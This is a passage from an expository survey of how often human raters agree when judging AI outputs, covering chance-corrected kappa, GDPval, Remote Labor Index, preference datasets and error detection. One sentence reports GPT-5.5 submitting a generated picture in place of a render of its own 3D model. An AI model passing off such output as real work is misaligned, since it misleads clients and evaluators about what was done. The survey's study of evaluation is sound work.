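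Chance agreement accounts for part of the 12-point difference between acceptability (84%) and preferences (72%), because raters agree by chance more often when most outputs are acceptable. If raters accepted half of the outputs, 84% agreement would be a kappa of 0.68. If they accepted 80%, it would be 0.50. The 72% agreement on preferences is a kappa of at most 0.44, assuming raters had no general lean towards the first or second output. So after correcting for chance, raters agreed more on acceptability than on preferences unless they accepted more than about 83% of the outputs.

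### Professionals and subject experts

The raters so far were mostly generalists making fairly quick judgments. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, used professionals who took much longer. For 220 of the tasks, people who worked in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

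Each grader's verdict $H$ is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is

$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Two graders score 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they make opposite choices, and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. For example, if two of three graders prefer the model's work and the third calls a tie, the three pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.67. Agreement averaged 70.8% across the benchmark.

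Half credit raises the level that chance would produce. Suppose graders call ties a fraction $t$ of the time and otherwise toss coins. They make opposite choices with probability $(1-t)^2/2$, and exactly one of them calls a tie with probability $2t(1-t)$, so their expected agreement is

$$1 - \frac{(1-t)^2}{2} - t(1-t) = \frac{1+t^2}{2}$$

Agreement expected by chance is 50% without ties and 52% if a fifth of verdicts are ties. Measured against that, an agreement of 70.8% corresponds to a weighted kappa of about 0.4. Weighted kappa handles ordered scores like these, though Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less suitable for them.

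Agreement was highest for the less capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that graders could more easily tell these models' work from a human's and were less likely to prefer it. Here again, a wide quality gap raised agreement. This shows that graders could recognise a generally worse model, but not that they agreed on which tasks it had done well. If a model loses almost every comparison, graders can agree nearly all the time and still disagree about which few pieces of its work are good.

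The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. Raters should agree least when the model's work and the human's are about equally good, as they were here. If later models clearly outperform the professionals, raters should agree more when comparing those models with the same human work, even if agreement on how to rank the models against each other stays low.

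In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts compared two long AI-written research reports instead of one by a model and one by a human. This is a better test of agreement on strong outputs because reviewers and an automated checker had first removed reports with obvious factual errors, muddled citations or superficial reasoning, then kept the two best for each question. The experts, who all had at least a master's degree, chose the report they preferred overall, considering its usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question.

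Their 71.4% agreement gives a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.428, with a confidence interval of 0.412 to 0.444. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen at random. The other 42.2% of the training labels therefore come from two-to-one votes. Kappa was higher for science and technology (0.476) than for daily life (0.371), in line with the difference between law and the arts.

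### The figures side by side

The table gives the main figure or figures from each study that measured agreement between people. For HelpSteer2-Preference, it gives the value before filtering.

| Study | Who rated | What they compared | Measure | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019 | Researcher and paid rater | Several summaries | Same pick | 38% | 25% with four options |
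| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two trained raters | Two summaries | Same choice, indifference left out | 72% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Researcher and trained rater | Two summaries from one model | Same choice, indifference left out | 77% | 50% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Screened contractors; unscreened contractors | Ranked outputs for general requests | Agreement, with ties possible | 72.6%; 77.3% | 50% without ties |
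| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 | Researcher and crowdworker | Two chat responses | Same choice, ties and weakest preferences left out | 63% | 50% |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?*, 2023 | Two raters | Two responses | Half credit when one rater calls a tie | 72% | 50% or more |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Crowdworkers | Two responses, overall | Agreement | 61.65% | 50% without ties |
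| *RMB*, 2024 | Students | Two responses, for helpfulness | Agreement | 70% | 50% without ties |
| *HREF*, 2024 | Four crowdworkers with degrees | Two responses | Each rater against the others | 67.0% | 50% without ties |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Three to five raters | Two responses | Weighted kappa, no ties allowed | 0.489 | 0 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025 | Professionals | Model's work and a human's | Half credit when one rater calls a tie | 70.8% | 50% or more |
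| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 2026 | Three experts | Two long reports | Same choice | 71.4% | 50% |
| *SHARD*, 2026 | Three crowdworkers | Two responses, for helpfulness | Kappa, ties allowed | 0.48 | 0 |

If exactly one grader called a tie in 20% of GDPval's grader pairs, giving those pairs no half credit would lower its agreement rate to 60.8%. A study that leaves out ties can also report higher agreement than one that forces a choice, because it drops comparisons that at least one person found too close to call.

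The two kappas in the table are almost equal but measure different things. In HelpSteer2-Preference, disagreement about how much better a response was lowers the kappa even when raters preferred the same one, while opposite choices lower it only a little if both preferences were slight. In SHARD, raters only chose a response or a tie.

Unlike agreement between two raters, agreement with a researcher measures how well raters have learned the researcher's standard. A project can therefore raise it by training raters, without making that standard more widely shared.

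### Whether expertise and time raise agreement

Professionals who spent over an hour on each GDPval comparison agreed about as often as the raters who compared short summaries in 2020. The lawyers in JudgmentBench and the experts who ranked deep-research systems for Hwang and colleagues agreed less often, about 55% of the time, though the rule for counting ties lowered the figure in the deep-research study.

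Expertise may still help raters agree. A legal document or a market analysis has many more features to weigh than a summary of a Reddit post, and non-experts might have agreed about them even less often than experts did. To test this, researchers would need to give the same pairs to both groups. Stiennon and colleagues came closest. In their study, researchers and trained raters judged summaries from the same model, and the researchers agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with the raters. But the researchers' advantage was familiarity with the task rather than professional knowledge of a subject.

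Extra time and knowledge may change what people disagree about. A crowdworker may choose a response without noticing a broken link, while a professional with an hour will probably find it and then have to decide how much it matters. GDPval's graders considered structure, style, formatting and relevance as well as correctness. When Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons, they found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed instructions. Two graders could notice all of these faults and still disagree about whether a well-formatted report that misses an instruction is better than a poorly formatted one that follows them all. This explanation is plausible but not a finding, because the sorted reasons show why models lost but not why graders disagreed.

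In Stiennon and colleagues' project, discussion raised agreement much more than expertise did. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Some of that increase may come from one person deferring to another, and people who have conferred no longer give independent judgments. Still, discussion would probably not have removed so much of the disagreement if most of it came from fixed differences in taste.

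## Why raters disagree about strong outputs

Two raters can disagree about a pair of strong outputs for at least four reasons. One might have chosen differently on another day. They might have stable differences in taste, or they might have understood the request differently. One might also have noticed an error that the other missed. Researchers can't tell which of these reasons applies from a single choice by each rater, so they need extra tests.

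| Source of disagreement | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary noise | Ask the same raters again after a delay | Raters often reverse their own choices |
| Stable differences of taste | Add raters and ask each of them twice | The group splits, but each rater repeats the same choice |
| A request with several readings | State who is asking and what they need | Agreement rises |
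| An error that only one rater noticed | Point out the error to both raters | The rater who missed it changes sides |

### Asking the same rater twice

Adding raters isn't enough to separate noise from taste. Suppose 60% of a large group choose answer A over answer B. Everyone in the group might have the same 60% chance of choosing A on any given day, or 60% of them might firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. Two different raters agree 52% of the time either way. But if everyone has the same 60% chance, a rater who judges the pair twice will repeat the choice only 52% of the time, whereas raters with firm preferences will always repeat it. In general, for any one pair,

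$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between raters} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_r)$$

Here $p_r$ is rater $r$'s chance of choosing A, and the variance is taken across raters. The difference is zero when every rater has the same chance, and 2 × 0.24 = 48 points when the group consists of firm supporters of A and B. (The formula assumes that raters don't remember their first choice.)

Researchers rarely collect the data for this test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person seldom judges the same output twice.

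*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test with recent models. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote both responses, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

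These participants had asked the questions themselves, so they knew what they had meant, and their tastes probably didn't change much in three days. Most of the reversals are therefore probably noise. Since two different people usually agree between 60% and 77% of the time, noise could account for much of their disagreement too. However, the sample is very small, so the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. A second answer of "about the same" also seems to have been counted as a reversal.

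Ghafouri and colleagues found larger reversals in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI responses. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion but had to give a score anyway, and 14 as preferences the person had constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers picked these 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the proportions don't measure how often raters lack an opinion.

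Forced choices probably add to the noise. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models a rater as having a stable set of acceptable answers, from which the format may force a single choice. A rater who would be happy with either of two responses could pick a different one each time without changing their mind.

Raters can be much more stable when they are asked instead how similar two responses are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people's similarity ratings changed little when they saw the same pair again after a long delay with the order reversed.

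### Different weights on the same qualities

Raters can agree about every quality of two answers and still disagree about which is better, because they weight those qualities differently. Suppose two raters give the same scores out of 10 for accuracy and brevity. In their overall judgments, the first weights accuracy at 70% and brevity at 30%, and the second reverses those weights.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | First rater's total | Second rater's total |
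|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

Both raters prefer A to B, because A is better on both qualities. Between C and D, the first rater prefers C and the second prefers D. Each rater will make the same choices every time, however carefully they read.

A trade-off doesn't always divide them. If one answer is ahead by $a$ points on accuracy and behind by $b$ points on brevity, a rater prefers it when the weight on accuracy is more than

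$$w^* = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

For C and D, this threshold is 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5, which lies between the raters' weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If C were five points more accurate than D and only one point less brief, the threshold would be 1/6, and both raters would prefer C. Strong outputs seem especially likely to divide raters this way, because an answer that is worse on every quality has usually been eliminated already.

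*JudgeProfile* (2026) compares people's overall preferences with their judgments of specific attributes. Seven raters judged 23 pairs of responses. Agreement on the preferred response fell to 40% on the most disputed pair, the rate when six raters split three to three. Agreement on attributes was at least 58% on every pair. The researchers chose most of the pairs because AI judges disagreed about them, so these figures show that people can agree more about attributes than about which response they prefer, but not how common this is.

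*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports something similar for conversations with people who have dementia. Raters compared replies from a model trained as a caregiver with replies from other models. The raters agreed less when the replies were close in quality (kappa was 0.43 for comparisons with GPT-5.4), and their written reasons showed that they had different priorities.

Raters' written explanations may not reveal why they disagree. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. Some justified the rejected response using details found only in that response, which suggests that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. However, participants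 could no longer see the two responses side by side, and some may have had suspicions they didn't report.

### Requests with more than one reading

Many requests don't say who is asking or why. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that extra context could reverse many, perhaps most, preferences. For instance, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor asked it.

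Even careful raters will disagree if they fill in missing context differently. Suppose 60% of raters assume that a request came from a patient and 40% assume that it came from a doctor. One answer suits patients and the other suits doctors, and raters choose the answer that suits their assumed reader 90% of the time. The answer that suits patients then gets 58% of the votes (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and two raters agree only 51% of the time. If the request said who was asking, they would agree 82% of the time.

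*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to add missing context to real requests, in the form of follow-up questions and answers about details such as the user's expertise or the level of detail wanted. Three people judged each pair of responses. Agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points among people, and by about 3 to 10 among automated judges, when they had the context. The context also changed which model won in some comparisons.

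The small rise in agreement among people suggests that missing context was not the main reason they disagreed. The context may not explain all of the rise, because raters who received it also had to check each response against every stated requirement before giving an overall preference, and this step alone might have increased agreement.

Malaviya and colleagues had a language model classify 3,580 requests from five benchmarks, allowing more than one label per request. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, but only 2% as having several possible meanings. Raters therefore usually know what a question means but have to guess what kind of answer would be useful.

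The instructions to raters can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Asking each rater twice would not expose this problem, since each would apply their own definition consistently. Their disagreement would look like a difference in taste, although a clearer instruction might remove it.

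### Errors that one rater misses

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much each of ten types of error lowered people's overall scores for a piece of writing. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for these errors. The outputs were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of the time. A different group scored the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they considered important.

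Six of the ten types had a measurable effect on scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request had much smaller effects. The other four types each occurred in less than 1% of outputs, so we can't tell from the study how much raters would mind them.

Factual errors probably counted for little because raters have to know or look up the facts to recognise them, whereas a refusal is obvious. Hosking and colleagues expect raters to take the shortcut of relying on features that are easier to judge. The labels for factual errors were also less reliable than those for refusals (AC1 agreement of 0.64, compared with 0.94), and unreliable labels generally make an effect look smaller than it is. The low weight therefore doesn't mean that people are indifferent to errors they know about.

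The researchers also tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They told models to respond either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, then compared crowdworkers' error labels with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers marked too few factual errors overall, and they missed more when the tone was assertive. They marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. These results exclude refusals, which were common among the cautious responses. The researchers' checks were not blind or independent, but only large errors in them could reverse this pattern.

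A hidden error causes disagreement only if some raters notice it and others miss it. If each of two raters has an independent chance $r$ of noticing an error, the probability that exactly one notices it is $2r(1-r)$. That is 50% when $r$ is 0.5, but only 18% when $r$ is 0.1. An assertive tone could therefore increase agreement if it leads nearly all raters to miss an error.

Measuring how many disagreements come from missed errors would require showing raters the errors they missed and asking them to score the outputs again. Hosking and colleagues did not do this with their crowdworkers. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, discussion may have raised agreement partly by revealing missed errors, but discussion can also help raters agree on how to read a request.

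### What raters disagreed about in two large datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why raters disagreed in two datasets that kept every rater's judgment. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five raters separately scored each response in about 12,000 pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

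The researchers called a pair of responses "diverging" if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories.

| Class | Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
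|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | The responses follow different valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
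| Refusals | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a disagreement could have several causes. Three of the researchers labelled the same sample to check the categories, and their kappa was just under 0.6 in both datasets.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. The table suggests that errors are a less common cause than style, but it has no category for momentary noise in raters' judgments, which nobody could identify by reading a pair of responses. Responses also often differ in length when raters agree, so a length difference is only a plausible explanation for a disagreement.

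Noise could produce a large share of disputed pairs even if all raters had the same tastes. If each of four raters independently had a 90% chance of choosing the better response, 34% of pairs would still have at least one dissenting vote. This figure is only roughly comparable to MultiPref's 39%, because MultiPref's raters could call ties and the researchers left out pairs with only slight preferences.

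Their experiments with reward models are better evidence that noise doesn't explain all the disagreement. They trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on the majority's choices in MultiPref, then tested it on 500 new pairs. The model gave its preferred response an average 80% chance of winning on diverging pairs and 79% on pairs where no rater opposed the majority. If the responses in diverging pairs were simply close in quality, the model should have scored them similarly. Training on every rater's choice lowered these averages to 66% and 67%, respectively.

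In HelpSteer2, the model was slightly less confident on diverging pairs, at 72% compared with 75%. In MultiPref, an automated judge that could call ties also picked a winner about as often on diverging pairs (74%) as on pairs with high agreement (73%).

Zhang and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, so that it could represent a response that some people love and others dislike. They measured how well each model identified strongly disputed pairs using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair gets a higher dispute score than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the standard model scored 0.458 and the new one scored 0.615, with almost the same accuracy at predicting preferences. The text of the responses therefore helps to predict disputes in ways that a small gap between their scores doesn't capture,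 although an AUROC of 0.615 is still far from reliable.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

Developers often treat disagreement as noise, so they use the majority's choice as the correct label or remove disputed pairs. This makes sense if raters are trying to identify the same thing and sometimes fail. The best evidence for this view is that people reverse many of their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded slight preferences from its main experiments because participants repeated few of them.

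Other researchers treat disagreement as information about a divided population. A response that 60% of people prefer and 40% dislike is different from one that everyone mildly prefers, and a majority label hides the difference. Zhang and colleagues could predict disagreement from the text, which is good evidence for this view. In 74 of their 500 MultiPref test pairs, each response also had at least one rater who considered it significantly better. But these opposing preferences are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

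Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how researchers should treat rater disagreement depends on how subjective the task is. If raters are counting how often a name appears in a document, anyone who disagrees with the true count has made a mistake. If they are identifying sexist language, their experiences and beliefs affect the answer, so researchers should preserve the disagreement. Comparing two strong outputs usually involves both kinds of task, such as checking a date and deciding whether a joke is funny.

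Trying to remove disagreement can damage validity. Kraus and Kroll describe a project that used strict definitions to classify violence on television. The raters agreed, but few viewers would accept the resulting classification, which put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Removing inconsistent raters can also change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't just random noise. But the limits of the scale might explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates almost everything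 near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, which would require far fewer judgments than asking every rater to judge everything twice. With several raters per item, this would be enough to estimate how much of the disagreement in a dataset is noise. The remaining disagreement would still include differences in taste, different readings of the request, and errors that some raters consistently miss.

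## How often raters agree that an output contains an error

Raters tend to agree more about whether an output contains an error than about which of two outputs is better, but the difference depends on how much they already know about the error. The most useful evidence comes from studies that collected both kinds of judgment on the same outputs, because otherwise differences in the raters or the outputs could explain the result.

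### Checking for a described bug

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of computer code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. Contractors then read the code, the description of the bug and four critiques, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each critique.

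The contractors answered several questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "unsure". The questions included whether the critique pointed out the described bug, whether it missed any serious problem, and whether it raised a nitpick or a problem that didn't exist. The contractors also rated how good each critique was compared with the others.

Contractors agreed significantly more about whether a critique mentioned the described bug than about whether it was comprehensive or included nitpicks. Every question used a seven-point scale, so the format probably doesn't explain the difference. To check for the described bug, a contractor only has to compare two short texts, the description and the critique. Judging whether a critique is comprehensive requires knowing about every serious problem in the code, including any that nobody has described, and deciding whether a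 complaint is a nitpick is partly a matter of taste.

In the question about the bug, raters check a named error, so they already know what to look for. High agreement on this question doesn't show that contractors would agree about whether the code had a bug if they had to search for one themselves.

McAleese and colleagues also measured how often two contractors preferred the same critique overall. Agreement was low for code from real ChatGPT answers with low ratings, where contractors had no description of a bug. It was significantly higher for code with an inserted bug, where contractors could read a description of the bug.

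The description may explain only part of this increase, because the code was different too. Inserted bugs were more severe on average than the bugs contractors had found in ordinary answers. A critique that catches a severe bug is clearly better than one that misses it, so the critiques may have differed more in quality. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing the description to only half of the contractors who rate the same critiques.

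Ties may also have affected the result, because McAleese and colleagues broke them at random, which pulls agreement towards 50%. If two contractors agree 75% of the time when both have a preference, but each independently rates the critiques as equal 20% of the time, measured agreement would be only 66%. If ties were more common without a described bug, breaking them at random would have exaggerated how much the description increased agreement.

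### Acceptable work and better work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attempt 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs, that professionals had already completed. Raters compared an agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In a separate task, they compared two agents' work and either chose one or called them equal. Raters agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable and 56.9% of the time on the comparisons between agents.

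Much of this difference exists because most of the work was bad. The six agents completed 0.8% to 2.5% of projects acceptably, so raters who rejected everything without looking would have always agreed with each other and nearly always been right.

Correcting for chance requires the share of individual verdicts that were passes, but the published pass rates are based on majority verdicts. The kappas below are therefore ranges estimated from the published figures, not results from the paper. Suppose three raters judged every piece of work, and 94.4% is the average agreement between two of them. Two raters then disagreed 5.6% of the time. When three raters split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the raters must have split on 8.4% of the work (5.6% × 3/2). If 2% of the work passed by majority, kappa depends on how many of those passes were unanimous.

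| | All passes unanimous | All passes by two votes to one |
|---|---|---|
| Passed 3–0 | 2.0% | 0% |
| Passed 2–1 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Failed 2–1 | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Failed 3–0 | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| Individual verdicts that were passes | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Chance that a second rater passes work that the first rater passed | 42% | 19% |

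On these assumptions, a rater who accepted a piece of work could expect another rater to reject it more often than not.

The range for kappa depends on how many raters judged each piece of work and how much of the work they passed. Mazeika and colleagues describe three independent evaluations in one place but two or three elsewhere. If the 94.4% is agreement between two raters, with a third only breaking ties, kappa could be as low as about zero. On the other hand, the researchers audited every pass to remove mistaken ones, so the raters' majorities may have passed more than 2% of the work. If they passed 4%, kappa among three raters would be between 0.29 and 0.56.

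For the comparisons, Mazeika and colleagues give a chance level of 33%, which makes kappa about 0.35. This is about the highest value kappa could have, because chance agreement is 33% only if raters use all three answers equally often, and is higher otherwise. If half of the verdicts were ties and the rest were evenly divided between the two agents, chance agreement would be 37.5% and kappa would be 0.31. If two thirds were ties, kappa would be 0.14.

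Agreement on the two questions may therefore have been similar after correcting for chance, despite the gap of 37.5 percentage points. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the advantage for acceptability was smaller but more likely to remain after the correction.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that raters made opposite choices in only 5.9% of comparisons, and conclude that raters almost always agreed about the direction. Ties could account for much of this low rate. Raters who called ties two thirds of the time and otherwise chose at random would make opposite choices about 5.6% of the time. If the 5.9% refers to pairs of raters, giving half credit when only one rater calls a tie, as GDPval does, would raise agreement on comparisons from 56.9% to about 75.5%.

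Raters seem to have been right to reject so much of the work, despite the low kappa for acceptability. Two of the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen projects and found no work that raters had mistakenly rejected. Many faults were obvious, such as corrupt files or a video lasting eight seconds instead of the requested eight minutes. Judging acceptability took 11.4 minutes on average, compared with 17.4 minutes for a comparison, because raters could stop as soon as they found a critical flaw. Comparisons usually required them to decide which of two failures was less bad.

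The researchers had also revised their instructions and audited raters until they agreed on acceptability at least 85% of the time on a random subset of projects. The 94.4% figure comes from raters using the final instructions. Raters with less guidance might have agreed less, even about weak work.

Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had a pass rate of 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. If raters now pass about 16% of the work and kappa is still between 0.16 and 0.39, they will agree between 77% and 84% of the time. Agreement could therefore fall from 94.4% to 80% without raters becoming less consistent, because rejection would be less predictable.

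Some faults in the newer work are also harder to see. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture from an image generator instead of a render of its own 3D model. The Center for AI Safety points out that a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the model to catch this. A rater who did so could easily reject the design while another, who looked only at the picture, accepted it.

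### Factual errors

Raters largely agree about factual errors when they can check a short answer against a list of correct ones. For *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), two of the researchers labelled a small language model's answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. An answer had to contain at least one of the reference answers to count as correct, and a refusal counted as incorrect. Cohen's kappa was 0.88, but it was lower, at 0.75, on questions with more than one possible meaning.

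Agreement is usually lower when raters have to find errors in longer text. For *GenAudit* (2024), two raters corrected 232 model-written summaries by removing or replacing words that the source document didn't support. Kappa, calculated from which words each rater changed, was 0.627. This measure is strict because raters who notice the same error may correct it differently. For example, one might replace only a wrong date while the other rewrites the whole phrase.

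Raters may also agree that something is wrong but disagree about what kind of error it is. In *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024), three raters classified errors in 60 texts that models had written from tables of data, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.622. The raters seldom left a text unmarked, but one of them labelled several wrong words as errors of context. Asking only whether each text contained an error might have raised percent agreement, but not necessarily kappa, since nearly every text had one.

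In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) tested people's accuracy as well as their consistency. They created ReaLMistake, a set of 900 responses from GPT-4 and the weaker Llama 2 70B. One expert labelled whether each response contained an error, and a second verified the label. Three experts then judged 210 responses, and their average F1 score against the existing labels was 95.7 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged responses that really have errors, with recall, the share of responses with errors that a rater flags.

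Kamoi and colleagues describe this score as high agreement, but it can't be compared with a kappa. Between 62% and 81% of responses in each part of the dataset contained errors, so a rater who flagged everything would score about 83 on average. The experts scored much higher, with precision between 95% and 100%.

Kamoi and colleagues had also designed the tasks so that errors would be objective. One task was to write a maths problem that met stated requirements, such as including a specific number, and another was to check each part of a claim against evidence. They excluded tasks like summarisation, where raters must decide which points are important, and removed the 3.8% of cases that were subjective or had other kinds of errors. The result shows that experts can reliably label carefully defined errors, but it doesn't show that most errors in ordinary outputs are as clear.

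The experts' F1 scores were lower on GPT-4's responses (90.0 to 95.5) than on Llama 2's (98.3 to 100). This may mean that a stronger model's errors are harder to find, but F1 also tends to be higher when errors are more common. A rater who flagged every response would score about 77 on GPT-4's responses and 89 on Llama 2's. Each expert score comes from only 35 responses, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

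Raters sometimes agree less about factual correctness than about fluency. In *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading* (2022), three raters compared long answers for fluency, relevance and factual correctness, and looked up factual statements on Wikipedia and other websites. They agreed most on fluency in every comparison, though in one comparison their agreement was higher on correctness ("moderate") than on relevance ("fair"). Raters can judge fluency just by reading, but two people researching the same long answer may check different claims or find different sources.

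Two raters may agree on a factual error that isn't there because both have a bad impression of the response. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the model had written for a different request. Such a response would be off topic but no less factually accurate, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first, which then influences how they judge each error.

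### When comparisons produce more agreement

Research on translation shows that looking for errors does not always produce more agreement than comparing outputs. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations of news articles in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two, with ties allowed. The same three raters judged each translation in all three ways.

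Raters highlighted the incorrect words in each translation and recorded the type and severity of each error. These determined how many penalty points the translation received, and the translation with fewer points ranked higher. Song and colleagues then used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well raters agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another.

| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
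|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better of two translations | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Raters agreed only slightly more when choosing between translations than when marking errors one translation at a time, and the difference for German was negligible. Agreement increased most when they marked errors in two translations side by side, but this increase was much smaller for Chinese. Agreement was low in every case, probably in part because Song and colleagues deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality.

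One of their examples shows how a missed error can reverse a ranking. A Chinese article about tourism in Singapore mentioned the coronavirus, which one translation called the "new crown epidemic". That translation lost six points for this major error and a minor grammar mistake. The other translation lost three points for three minor errors. A rater who missed "new crown" would have taken only one point from the first translation and ranked it higher.

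Raters were also inconsistent about errors that appeared in both translations. When they judged Chinese translations one at a time, they marked the same words in both only 27% of the time, compared with 68% when they judged them side by side. For German, the figures were 45% and 79%. Marking a shared error in only one translation makes the two appear to differ where they don't.

These alphas measure agreement about rankings, not about which words are wrong, so they don't contradict the finding that contractors agree about a described bug. The translators had to search for errors, and any error they missed could change the ranking. If the goal is only to rank translations, there is little reason to build the ranking from errors marked in each translation separately, because choosing the better translation took about 60% less time and produced at least as much agreement.

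Raters can also agree very often when they compare responses of very different quality. Hosking and colleagues paired a misplaced response with one that answered the request, and crowdworkers gave the misplaced response a lower overall score more than 97% of the time. Many people would find that choice easier than deciding whether either response contained a factual error.

### Which features raise agreement

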